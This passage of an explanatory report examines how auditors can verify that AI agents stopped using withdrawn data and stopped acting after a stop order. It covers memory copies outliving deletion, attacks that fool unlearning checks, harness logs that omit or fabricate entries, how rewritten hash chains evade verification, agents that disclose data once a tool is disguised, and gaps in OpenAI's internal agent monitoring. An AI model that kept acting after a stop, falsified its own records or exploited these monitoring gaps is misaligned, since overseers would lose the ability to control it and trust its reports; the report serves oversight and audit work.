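| Source database | It refuses to release her number for offers, but still releases invoices to the bookkeepers | The dated withdrawal, and the access log | Exports that staff made earlier |
| Current context, the text the harness sends to the model | The harness removes her record and whatever the model derived from it, or ends the session | The text of every later request to the model | Whether the model's provider kept earlier requests |
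| Long-term memory | No later message or decision draws on her record or on notes derived from it | A list of the derived notes, with a removal entry for each | Notes whose origin nobody recorded |
| Search index | Searches for offers no longer return her record | Test searches, and an inspection of the index files | Deleted entries still on the disk |
| Caches | Stored results expire, or the company clears them | A clearing entry, or an expiry time that the software enforces | Caches at outside services |
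| Logs | Auditors may read them, but nothing feeds them back to the agent or into training | The access log of the log store | Copies that left the log store earlier |
| Tool providers, such as a text-messaging company | The provider ends its use for offers and deletes what it no longer needs | The wholesaler's dated notice, and the provider's own deletion record | Anything the provider doesn't disclose |
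| Fine-tuned model, one with extra training on the company's data | The company retrains it without her record, or retires it | The list of training data, and the model version that handles each request | Whether her record still influences the output |

The guesthouse owner sees only whether more texts arrive. A month without one is weak evidence that the agent has stopped using her data, because it may have had no offer to send her.

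Data in the current context is easy to overlook. A harness usually resends the earlier conversation with each request, so the model can keep receiving her number after the database has stopped releasing it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes tracking which messages derive from which earlier ones, so that deleting a message also deletes those derived from it. Without such tracking, it is simpler to end the session.

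Even a single provider may hold several copies of the same data under separate controls. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, ChatGPT handles deletion separately for saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps. A user who deletes a saved memory may not have deleted the chat it came from.

### Blocking new reads does not control the copies

At 09:05 the wholesaler's database starts refusing the sales agent's requests for the guesthouse owner's number. Those refusals are good evidence that the agent has stopped reading her data from the database. But on Friday the agent saved a note containing her number, her usual soap order and her preference for texts. At 10:00 it uses the note to send her an offer. It doesn't contact the database to do this, so the access log has no record of it.

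Zhou and Zhang distinguish access to a source from control over information an agent has already obtained, because the agent can still have a cached result after it loses access to the source. Controlling such copies requires rules that also cover notes, messages and transfers to other services.

*LEDGER* (2026), a design for agent memory, defines deletion in a way an auditor could test. Once a user asks the agent to forget a fact, the memory must never return it, even in answer to a question about the past, unless the user states it again. The memory could meet this standard even if a copy of the fact remained on disk.

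### Notes and summaries outlast the original

Deleting the original message often does little to stop an agent from using the data in it. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, gave an agent an invented secret, let the harness copy it into a summary, and then deleted the original. A matched agent went through the same steps but never received the secret, so any difference between the two had to come from the exposure. When asked one direct question, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reproduced the deleted secret in about two thirds of cases, while the matched agent never did.

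Searching the memory for the secret itself wouldn't always have revealed the problem. In another experiment, only the separate parts of a code and a public rule for combining them survived, and three models reassembled the code in 62 to 99 per cent of cases.

When the harness deleted or rebuilt every summary that drew on the original message, no secret reappeared in the tested settings. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) also reports that rewriting the summary, removing it or replacing it with a redaction mark all worked, while deleting only the original left the copy in the summary about as recoverable as if nothing had been deleted.

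A filter that only stops an agent from saving a secret again is not enough. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) reproduces results from *AfterDeleteBench* for 200 pairs of agents. The exposed agents disclosed the secret in 73.5 per cent of cases with or without the filter. The filter prevented all new writes, but agents still disclosed the secret in a fresh session in 68 per cent of cases because the old summary remained.

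A test that finds nothing does not prove that an agent has stopped using the data. Saleh and colleagues found that their scoring program sometimes recorded a failure even though the model had disclosed the secret, because the format was wrong. The test also has to cover every place from which the data could resurface, including derived copies. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence on repairing such copies.

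Finding those copies requires a record of which notes came from which messages. The benchmark was designed to have a complete record, but working systems may not have one. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) notes that Mem0, a memory product for agents, leaves consistent deletion and auditing to the application that uses it.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) proposes a method that works without finding the copies. Its software encrypts each note with a key that it computes partly from the keys of everything the model saw while writing the note. Destroying the original message's key makes every note derived from that message unreadable, including copies in backups.

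The test used ten long conversations containing 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, and a model wrote the memory. After the request to forget, an attacker with every file and the current keys could recover 70 of the secrets with ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had its own unrelated key, and none when the keys were linked.

However, the method also removes notes that only might contain the forgotten data. If a share *p* of the original messages is forgotten, a note based on *f* messages survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)<sup>*f*</sup>. With *p* at 1 per cent, a note based on four messages has a 96 per cent chance of surviving, and one based on 100 messages has a 37 per cent chance. In the test, forgetting 1 per cent of messages erased 73 per cent of the notes when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8 per cent when it worked from four messages at a time. The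 wholesaler should therefore avoid weekly summaries that mix many customers. The auditor would also need evidence that nobody had kept the old key, since a backup would make the notes readable again.

The software's own searches can miss some copies. An agent's search index usually stores text as vectors, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. According to *Ghost Vectors* (2026), common vector databases mark a vector as deleted but leave it in the file, so a search can find no record while the vector is still on the disk. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. An empty search result may be adequate evidence that the agent no longer retrieves the number, but it doesn't show that the number has been erased.

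### Checking permission again during use

In usage control, software checks a permission before a use begins and again while the use continues. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea to a model called UCON, in which facts behind a decision, such as consent, can change during the use.

Suppose the sales agent loads a list of 400 customers at 08:50 and texts them one by one. The guesthouse owner withdraws her consent at 09:00, and the agent reaches her name at 09:12. If the wholesaler's software checks consent only when the agent loads the list, she still gets the text. With usage control, the texting tool checks again just before each message and blocks hers.

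The check also has to take purpose into account, because the wholesaler may still use her address for invoices. Agents can drift from one purpose to another without anyone deciding they should. Keivan Navaie, a former adviser to the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example in an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An assistant that has to arrange a follow-up with a doctor notices a mention of diabetes in an attached note and labels the mailbox "endocrinology". Navaie proposes "purpose locks". When an agent tries to widen its goal, the software blocks the change, asks for new consent or refers the change to a person.

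To check purposes afterwards, an auditor needs a trace that records each use of the data. The following entries are invented.

| Time | Data item | Purpose | Consent version | Recipient | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:58 | Customer 311, mobile number | Offers | 4, granted | Texting company | Allowed |
| 09:12 | Customer 311, mobile number | Offers | 5, withdrawn | Texting company | Refused |
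| 09:20 | Customer 311, invoice address | Accounts | Not based on consent | Accountant | Allowed |
| 09:40 | Note 77, derived from customer 311 | Offers | 4, granted | Texting company | Allowed |

The entry at 09:40 contradicts the claim that use for offers ended at 09:00. The consent version indicates that this probably happened because the software relied on an old copy of her consent. Without the purpose field, the auditor could not tell the lawful use at 09:20 from a violation. Without the link from note 77 to customer 311, a search for her record would have missed the text at 09:40.

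The purpose field is only as reliable as the software that fills it in. If the agent labels an offer as a "delivery notice", the message passes the check. The wholesaler could make this harder by giving the agent separate tools for offers and delivery notices, each with a fixed purpose, and the auditor could read a sample of the messages.

Usage control also works only where the software that uses the data checks for permission first. The wholesaler can add this check to its own texting tool, but the check doesn't cover the copy of the number that the texting company already has. Navaie recommends contracts that require such providers to keep detailed traces and offer a way to delete data by software. The auditor could then request the traces, although the provider would still be reporting on itself.

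### AudAgent: comparing an agent with its privacy policy

A program can carry out part of this comparison while the agent works. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2026), in *AudAgent*, a peer-reviewed paper in the *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (PoPETs), built one for people who run an agent on their own computer. It works as follows:

1. Four language models separately read the privacy policy. Each turns it into entries with five fields: the type of data, how the company collects it, the purpose, the recipients and how long the company keeps it.
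2. AudAgent keeps the types of data that at least three of the models found.
3. While the agent works, AudAgent monitors the traffic between the harness, the model and outside tools. Presidio, a Microsoft program that finds personal data in text, labels items such as email addresses, and AudAgent fills in the other four fields from the context.
4. AudAgent matches these labels to the policy's broader terms, so that "email address" counts as "contact information".
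5. For each type of data, a small set of rules follows the item from collection to use and disclosure. AudAgent reports a violation if a step breaks the policy or if the policy doesn't mention that type of data, and it can also block the action.

The vote among the models is meant to reduce misreadings. If each of *M* models is right with probability *α*, independently of the others, and *m* of them include an entry, the probability that the entry belongs in the policy is

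1 / (1 + ((1 − *α*)/*α*)<sup>2*m* − *M*</sup>).

For three votes out of four and an accuracy of 0.8, this gives 0.94. The real figure may be lower because models with similar training can make the same mistake.

In one demonstration, a user who had forbidden an agent to share certain email addresses with outside tools asked it to look up a friend. AudAgent detected the friend's address as the agent was sending it to a search tool. In another test, agents based on four companies' models all refused to enter a US Social Security number into a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, only the agent using GPT-4o still refused outright. Zheng and colleagues report that a built-in AudAgent rule blocked such disclosures for all four agents.

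AudAgent was less reliable at recognising personal data in general. In 100 test prompts, it found 75 per cent of the items, and 86 per cent of its labels were correct. In 100 samples from a harder collection, it found 52 per cent, and 64 per cent of its labels were correct. A tool that misses almost half of the items can catch violations, but if it reports none, that is weak evidence that none occurred. The wholesaler's auditor has an easier task, because they are searching for one known phone number and don't need to recognise every kind of personal data.

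The checks added between 0.12 and 0.51 seconds per task, going by the paper's timings, plus about 3.7 seconds when the program started. (The text of the paper gives 0.29 seconds as the lower figure.)

AudAgent checks retention only partly. It starts a timer when it first sees an item and compares the elapsed time with the policy's limit if the item reappears. If the guesthouse owner's number stays in a memory file for two years and the agent never uses it, AudAgent never makes this comparison. The timer also restarts whenever the agent collects the item again, so if an agent fetched her number from the database every night, the timer might never reach a 30-day limit.

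AudAgent doesn't cover withdrawn consent. Its five fields include no consent or consent version, and Zheng and colleagues leave users' rights out of their model. The purpose field wouldn't help, because its only values are "relevant" and "irrelevant", and data counts as relevant if the agent uses it later in the task. An offer texted to the guesthouse owner after her withdrawal would therefore count as a relevant use of her number. The wholesaler could add a rule at 09:00 that forbids sending her number to the texting company. But someone would have to add such a rule for each withdrawal, and AudAgent would still not detect what the texting company did with the number it already had.

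### Why removal from a trained model is hard to prove

A company that used the guesthouse owner's record to fine-tune a model can't find the record in the model and delete it, because training spreads the record's influence across the model's weights. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove that influence, ideally without retraining the model from scratch.

No one can tell from a model's weights alone whether a company used a particular record. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each to fit a batch of records. Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that a company can find another batch, without the record in question, that produces almost the same adjustment. It could then present a training history that never includes that record and ends in practically the same weights. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) concludes from their work that a company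 can get round an audit of the weights, or even of the sequence of training steps. An auditor therefore needs proof of the procedure the company actually ran. The 2025 paper offers proofs that take little computation, but they cover one unlearning method for convex models, which are mathematically much simpler than the language models behind agents.

The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides existing checks into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its internal parameters. A behavioural check might test whether the model is unusually confident about a record it should have forgotten, which can be a sign that it was trained on that record. Such checks are convenient because they need only the model's answers, but the company under audit controls those answers.

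*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows how a company could exploit this. One attack leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter in front of it. When a query contains a record the company was supposed to remove, the filter returns the kind of answer the model gives for similar data it never trained on. This deceived behavioural checks 97.7 per cent of the time on average. A second attack, for requests to remove a whole category of data, changed only the model's last layer and succeeded 97.0 per cent of the time.

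Their own check compares the model's internal activity before and after the supposed unlearning. It looks for changes that affect the removed records more than similar records the company kept, and requires at least two of four measures to agree. It was correct in 94.9 per cent of cases for individual records and 98.9 per cent for whole categories, and it rejected more than 99 per cent of attempts using the two attacks.

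These results don't yet help the wholesaler much. The main tests used image classifiers, not language models. The auditor needs copies of the model from before and after the removal, and has to run both in software that exposes their internal activity. The method also doesn't establish that customers are using the same model the auditor examined. A positive result shows that the model changed in a way that fits unlearning, but doesn't prove that the data has no remaining influence.

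Regulators have ordered companies to delete models without requiring a technical test of this kind. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The company had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. A company that lies in such a statement risks prosecution, but the statement gives an auditor nothing to check against other records.

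Proving that a company has stopped using a model is easier than proving that the model no longer retains certain data. If the wholesaler replaces the fine-tuned model with one that was never trained on customer records, the model service's request log can show which version handled each later request. Better still, the wholesaler could keep customer records out of training and store them in a memory where it can delete them.

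### Keeping proof of a deletion without keeping the data

A deletion record needs to identify the guesthouse owner somehow to be of any use if she complains, but including her number defeats part of the record's purpose.

One compromise is a keyed identifier. The wholesaler puts her number and a secret key into a standard function called HMAC, which returns a fixed-length code. The same number and key always give the same code, but nobody can work back to the number without the key. An ordinary hash, which uses no key, would be unsafe because a computer can try all 100 million possible eight-digit phone numbers within minutes. If she complains later, she gives her number, and the wholesaler recomputes the code and looks for a match.

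The code can then go into a minimal deletion receipt, such as this invented one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Customer | Keyed identifier only |
| Request | Consent for offers withdrawn, Monday 09:00 |
| Action | Two notes removed, index rebuilt, cache cleared, texting company notified |
| Check | Second search of memory, index and cache at 11:30 found nothing |
| Exceptions | Invoices kept for the accounts; last backup expires in 30 days |
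| Checked by | Data protection officer |

*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes software that issues receipts of roughly this kind. After a deletion, the software queries each of its stores again and marks the erasure complete only if it finds the data in none of them. On newer databases, it also seals the receipt with a keyed code that would reveal later changes. The receipts don't cover backups or copies on other machines, so the auditor would need separate evidence for those.

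Even a careful deletion can leave signs that a record once existed. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) found that excluding a record's own entries could leave such signs, and that comparing the resulting memory with one rebuilt from the remaining history helped to expose them. The wholesaler could run the same comparison on a sample of deletions before issuing receipts.

The deleted data can also return, for example when someone restores a backup. *AfterDeleteBench* filtered new writes using a list of keyed codes, and the wholesaler could use a similar list to block the guesthouse owner's number when it restores old data. The benchmark's filter recognised only exact matches, so an extra space would have let a number through. The wholesaler should therefore convert all numbers to one format before computing the codes.

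Keyed identifiers are still personal data while the wholesaler can link them to a customer, so it should keep the keys away from the agent and the sales staff. It should also use different keys for the receipts and the block list, because it needs the block list key for as long as the withdrawal stands but can destroy the receipt key once the period for complaints has passed. The receipts will then still show when it carried out each deletion, but nobody will be able to match one to a phone number.

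## Which records can prove that nothing happened after the stop?

Only records that the agent's operator does not write can prove that nothing happened after the stop, and they must capture every action the claim covers. The harness's own log is never enough, because an auditor can't tell from the log whether it is complete. A short proof and a set of experiments with coding agents, both from 2026 preprints, support this conclusion.

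### Turning "our agent stops when told" into a checkable claim

Suppose the wholesaler tells its suppliers that "our purchasing agent stops when told". Nobody can check this statement because it doesn't specify how quickly the agent stops, which stops it covers, or whether a payment already in a queue counts. Zhao advises companies to fill in the four elements of an auditable claim on a worksheet before they publish the claim. The wholesaler's worksheet could read as follows.

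| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Stop rule, version 2: from fifteen minutes after a stop order until a manager records a restart, nothing that relies on the agent's permissions takes effect |
| Actions and period | Every order, payment and message that relied on the purchasing agent's permissions, including those it passed to sub-agents, after any stop order in March |
| Records and writers | Stop orders and restarts (the ticket system, run by the IT department); accepted orders (each supplier's portal); completed payments (the payment service); sent messages (the mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email); the agent's steps (the harness) |
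| Decision rule | Contradicted if authentic records establish one late effect; supported if the records capture every such action and none is late; otherwise undecidable |

The new claim is narrower than the original because it allows fifteen minutes and doesn't cover the use of data. It also depends on the list of stop orders, a record that is easy to forget. If the manager gave an order by phone on 12 March and nobody wrote it down, the auditor would not look for late effects that day. The auditor could then find the claim supported even though the agent had carried on.

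The worksheet lists who wrote each record because a record's value depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. If a supplier will not release its portal log, the wholesaler finds this out while writing the claim and can leave that supplier out of it.

### One late payment can contradict the claim

The payment service's log shows that money left the account at 16:00 on the Tuesday described earlier, after the 14:21 deadline. No other record could show that the payment was on time, so the verdict would be the same even if the wholesaler had lost its harness log.

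However, the stop rule allows effects after a restart, so the payment breaks it only if no manager had restarted the agent. The auditor has to infer this from the absence of a restart entry. Zhao accepts such an inference only if the record that should contain the entry is complete for the period. If the IT department lost the ticket system's entries for Tuesday afternoon, one of them could have recorded a restart, so the verdict is undecidable. The auditor would report the loss separately, as a fault in record-keeping.

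The auditor also has to show that the agent caused the effect. In Zhao's teaching example, a mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log lists three. This mismatch alone does not show whether the agent sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account.

Zhao's proof that one exception is enough relies on two assumptions. The first is that independent writers accurately record what passes through them. The second is that the operator may leave actions out of its log but never adds one that did not happen. This second assumption matters when a late effect appears only in the harness log, because a faulty harness could have recorded an action that never took place.

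### Why the harness log cannot support the claim

Suppose that on a different afternoon the manager stops the agent at 14:06, the harness log ends at 14:07, and the auditor has only that log. The proof compares two things that could have happened.

1. In one history, nothing takes effect after the deadline, so the claim is true.
2. In the other, the agent emails a supplier at 14:50 and the harness writes no entry. The claim is false.
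3. The harness log is the same in both histories, so any method that reads only this log has to give the same verdict for both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A method that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore answer "undecidable".

The same argument applies to larger collections of records. If a late action could always have happened without changing any independent record, those records can never support the claim that nothing happened after the stop. Signatures and hash chains make later edits to a log detectable, but they do not help here because the missing email never had an entry to edit.

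The proof rules out certainty, but an auditor who accepts some risk could still treat a harness log with no entries after the stop as weak evidence that nothing happened, particularly if past comparisons had found that harness's log complete. However, a log's completeness in normal operation is a poor guide to its completeness in the minutes after a stop. Killing a harness can destroy its last log entries, and the work most likely to continue is in programs and services that never wrote to that log.

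An independent record is needed to support the claim that nothing happened after the stop, but it may not be enough, because the agent could have acted by a route the record does not cover. No log can rule that out, so the wholesaler has to do it another way, for instance with a firewall that lets the agent's computer connect only to the gateway.

### Harness logs with missing entries

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether someone who was not present during an agent's run can check the record afterward. They first examined sixteen open-source frameworks, mostly for coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and LangChain's Deep Agents. In all sixteen, only the harness writes the record. Thirteen keep no permanent audit log, and in the other three the harness writes that log too.

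Language models from two companies read the source code for this audit and found no framework with an independent record. People re-checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit excludes commercial products whose code is not public, such as Claude Code.

Some of these logs are incomplete even in ordinary use. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model to send only one. It saved neither the reply nor the rejection, so the log looked complete. For this reason or a similar one, SWE-agent's logs were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5.

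The missing calls had no outside effect because the harness had rejected them. They would still matter after a stop order, since a log that omits them would not show that an agent kept trying to act. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with a second log and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

### How well readers detect a false record

In the main experiment, five harnesses each carried out fourteen programming tasks, most of them repairs to faulty software, in runs of up to seven minutes. Three AI models and a panel of volunteers then read the records. From the records, the models identified the software fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent or less when they saw only the finished code.

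Readers were much worse at judging the record itself. The researchers copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy. Readers then saw one record at a time and had to decide whether someone had altered it.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
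| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude rarely raised a false alarm, so an auditor should follow up any record it flags. The absence of a flag is much less informative. If one record in ten were altered, a record that Claude had passed would still have about a 6 per cent chance of having been altered. The researchers deliberately made the changes subtle, revising their method until another strong model, shown both versions, could not reliably pick out the altered one. Readers may therefore detect clumsier changes more often.

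After a stop, the most likely fault in a record is a missing entry, and the models could not detect missing entries. In a further test, Dai and colleagues made the aider harness omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs. Claude judged 7 of these 14 records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 complete records. DeepSeek judged 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 complete records.

The models also overestimated how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent. Each model had to quote the passages behind its answers and mark those that rested on something other than the agent's own words. The share of quotations they marked was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share identified by a mechanical check of who wrote each passage. An auditor who has a model read the purchasing agent's log should therefore check separately whether "the order is cancelled" comes from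 the agent or from the supplier's portal.

### Adding a second writer

Dai and colleagues then had a separate program keep a second log outside the harness. It recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Software compared the two logs to find entries the harness had left out, which appeared only in the outside log, and entries it had fabricated or rewritten, which appeared only in the harness log.

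The clearest result, which Zhao also cites, comes from 28 runs in which the researchers made aider write a false record as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain in aider's log detected none of the 28, because the records were false from the start and nobody edited them later. The outside log exposed all of them.

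This test was easy because the researchers knew what was false in each run. In three harder tests, the software read one unfamiliar record at a time, as an auditor would.

| Runs | Altered records found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exceptions added afterwards |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
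| The remaining two harnesses, tested later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 runs are the best evidence because the researchers fixed every rule before any of those records existed. In the first two sets together, the comparison found 72 of the 74 missing entries, which are the kind of change that would hide an action taken after the stop.

Dai and colleagues found a weakness in the comparison when they gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. Entries with new wording all failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record passed, because the software checked only whether the outside log contained that sentence. A stricter version, in which each outside entry could match only one entry in the harness log, caught all 50 attempts in the next round. The wholesaler would need the same restriction when it compares orders. Otherwise, a second,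 unrecorded order for 200 boxes of gloves could match the harness's entry for the first.

A log of the model's conversation can also contain false information. In another experiment, a program changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached either the model or the harness's record, so the conversation log contained the false result too. The log of programs still showed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed. This is a reason to verify a stop with records of what happened rather than records of what the model read or wrote.

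The operator could also rewrite the second log. To check for this, the researchers compared their log of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs with the model provider's own copies, and every call was identical. A company whose provider keeps no such copies could not make this check.

These experiments took place in a sandbox, and none involved a stop order, another company or a payment. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the agent could reach the outside only through the logging program, so no model call could avoid it. The wholesaler's agent, by contrast, has a sub-agent on another server and invoices waiting at a payment service. The experiments are good evidence that comparing two logs reveals gaps, but the wholesaler would still have to find a second log that covers the places where its agent's actions could take effect after the stop.

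### Which second writer to use

Several organisations and components already record parts of the agent's work. The last column of the table shows how their records apply to the Tuesday afternoon when the sub-agent confirmed an order at 14:20 and the payment went out at 16:00.

| Second writer | What its records can show | What they leave out | Tuesday afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | Requests that leave through it, with their time and destination, and the content if the gateway can read it | Other routes, and whatever a service does later with a request it has accepted | Neither event: the sub-agent used another server, and the invoice had left at 13:50 |
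| Permission server | Keys and approvals it issued or withdrew, and each check that a service makes with it | What the agent did with a key, and services that reuse an earlier check | The withdrawal of a key, and perhaps the portal's last check of the sub-agent's key |
| Receiving service | Requests it accepted, refused or queued, and the effects that followed | Every other service, and who acted if people and agents share an account | The order in the portal's log, and the payment in the payment service's log |
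| Cloud provider | When rented computers ran and, if the customer has turned this on, which addresses they connected to | Usually the content of those connections, and computers outside that account | Perhaps a connection from the sub-agent's server to the portal at 14:20, but not what it ordered |
| Model provider | Each request for model output, and the reply | Actions by ordinary programs, and models from other providers | Requests from the sub-agent, if it used the model to confirm the order |

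The receiving services have the most useful records for a claim about late effects, because the effects happen there. But the auditor needs a log from every one of them, including any that nobody listed. The payment service's log can help find these, since it would include a payment to an unlisted supplier. A gateway log can also reveal an unlisted portal, whose records the auditor can then request.

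The permission server's records are stronger evidence when services check a key every time an agent uses it, because the agent then could not place a new order at 14:20 with a key withdrawn at 14:06.

The cloud provider writes the log, but the customer often controls the logging settings. Before relying on a log that shows no connections, the auditor should check whether logging was on throughout the period and whether anyone at the wholesaler could delete entries.

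Whether a record counts as independent also depends on who is checking it. Zhao treats a gateway run by a different team as independent of the agent's team. That may satisfy the wholesaler's own management, but the IT department and the purchasing team work for the same company, so a supplier in a dispute with the wholesaler would have reason to prefer its own portal log.

Two logs are useful together only if the auditor can match their entries. Zhao recommends recording a shared identifier with every action, along with details such as the recipient. A draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force lists seven fields as the minimum for an agent's audit log, and none covers such details. Under that minimum, the harness might record only "email sent", and the auditor could not tell which of two emails in the gateway's log the entry described.

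### How much of the activity do the records cover?

Even a company that builds AI models may not be able to observe all of its own agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks from 21 July 2026. A main aim was to estimate how much of the agents' use of models OpenAI's internal monitoring covered (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). The researchers had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen staff.

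CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that about 75 to 94 per cent of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring, which leaves 6 to 25 per cent outside. The estimate counts only agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as powerful. It covers the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and OpenAI agreed to publish only a broad summary and that OpenAI could redact sensitive information.

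OpenAI's own earlier figure was far more favourable, putting the traffic outside its monitoring at less than 0.1 per cent, mainly in custom or local set-ups, according to IT Brief UK. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because they may describe different traffic at different times. A coverage figure means little without the date, the traffic it measures and a definition of "covered". For example, traffic may be eligible for monitoring without being examined by a monitor or preserved in a log.

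Suppose a company's records capture a share *c* of its agents' actions, and the gaps fall at random. The chance that the records miss all *n* actions taken after the stop is (1 − *c*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For one such action, the chance is 6 per cent if *c* is 94 per cent and 25 per cent if *c* is 75 per cent. For three such actions, it is about 1.6 per cent if *c* is 75 per cent.

Gaps are unlikely to be random, however. If they occur mainly in particular set-ups, as OpenAI described, an agent in one of those set-ups could act a hundred times without appearing in the records. The wholesaler's sub-agent is in this position if only the main server has a gateway. An auditor should ask which agents, servers and services the records omit, as well as what percentage they capture.

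If the auditor finds no late effect but the records have a known gap, the full claim is undecidable. The wholesaler can still make a smaller claim that its records could support, such as "no payment that relied on the purchasing agent's permissions left our account after the deadline". The auditor can settle that claim with the payment service's log if every payment from the account goes through the service.

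## How are the logs protected, timed and kept?

A company can show that nobody has rewritten a log if another party holds a short code computed from the log beforehand. The logged times can show that an effect was late only if it missed the deadline by more than the clocks' possible error. The main standards for these logs are still drafts, and a detailed format proposed in August 2026 omits several things that a record of a stop needs.

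### Hash chains and checkpoints

A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different code. In a hash chain, every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If *m<sub>n</sub>* is the text of entry *n*, the hash of that entry is

*h<sub>n</sub>* = H(*m<sub>n</sub>*, *h*<sub>*n*−1</sub>),

where H is a standard function such as SHA-256. The entries below could come from a log of Tuesday's stop that the wholesaler's IT department keeps. The hashes are invented, and real ones are usually 64 characters long.

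| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:06, manager orders the agent to stop | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:20, sub-agent confirms the glove order | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | 14:31, portal refuses the sub-agent's key | b204 | 93fa |

If an administrator changes 14:20 to 14:05 in entry 2, that entry's hash is no longer b204, so it doesn't match the hash stored in entry 3. Removing entry 2, inserting another entry or changing the order also breaks the links.

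The end of the chain is less well protected. If someone deletes the last of three entries, the first two still fit together. After a stop, the last entries are also the most likely to show a late effect. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which each session should end with a closing entry that gives the number of entries and a hash of all the links. But if someone kills the harness, it never writes a closing entry, so its log looks the same as one that someone has cut short.

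An administrator who can rewrite the whole log can also repair the links. They could delete entry 2, put 7c1e into entry 3 as the previous hash, and recompute the hash of entry 3, which might become 51ac. The new log would pass every check. Another party needs a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash from before the rewrite, to expose the change. If the wholesaler had sent 93fa to its outside accountants at 14:35, a log ending in 51ac would not match. In the teaching example by Zhao, the agent's log is signed and chained and passes verification, but nobody outside the company holds a checkpoint, so the auditor can't rule out a rewrite.

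A checkpoint protects only the entries that precede it. With one checkpoint a day, the administrator has up to a day to rewrite new entries. The wholesaler could send an extra checkpoint when someone issues a stop order and another after the deadline. Neither would reveal an event that the log never contained.

The chain also protects only the fields that go into the hash. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a format that hashes seven fields of each entry, including the tool's name and the time, but not the inputs, the outputs or the error message. Someone could change an order from 200 boxes to 20, or delete the error message from a failed attempt to revoke a key, and the chain would still verify. The draft is therefore wrong to claim that the chain exposes a change to any field. The format also puts the checking program in the same archive as the log. An auditor should use their own copy, because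 whoever altered the log could have replaced the program with one that always reports success.

### Signatures and Merkle trees

A digital signature shows which key signed an entry. The writer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the company under audit holds the private key, it can still rewrite entries and sign the new ones. For agents whose identity an outside authority has certified, Sharif recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log and sign it with its own key.

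The auditor also needs to get the public key from a reliable source. In Stone's format, the archive contains the public key for checking its own signature. A forger could therefore sign a false log with a new key and enclose the matching public key.

Hash chains are slow for proving that one entry belongs to a long log, because the auditor needs every later entry up to the checkpoint. A Merkle tree avoids this. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Another party can hold the root as a checkpoint. In a log of four entries, an auditor who has entry 2 and the root needs only two more hashes to prove that the entry is present, the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The auditor hashes entry 2, hashes the result with the hash of entry 1, hashes that result with the combined hash, and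 checks that the final hash matches the root.

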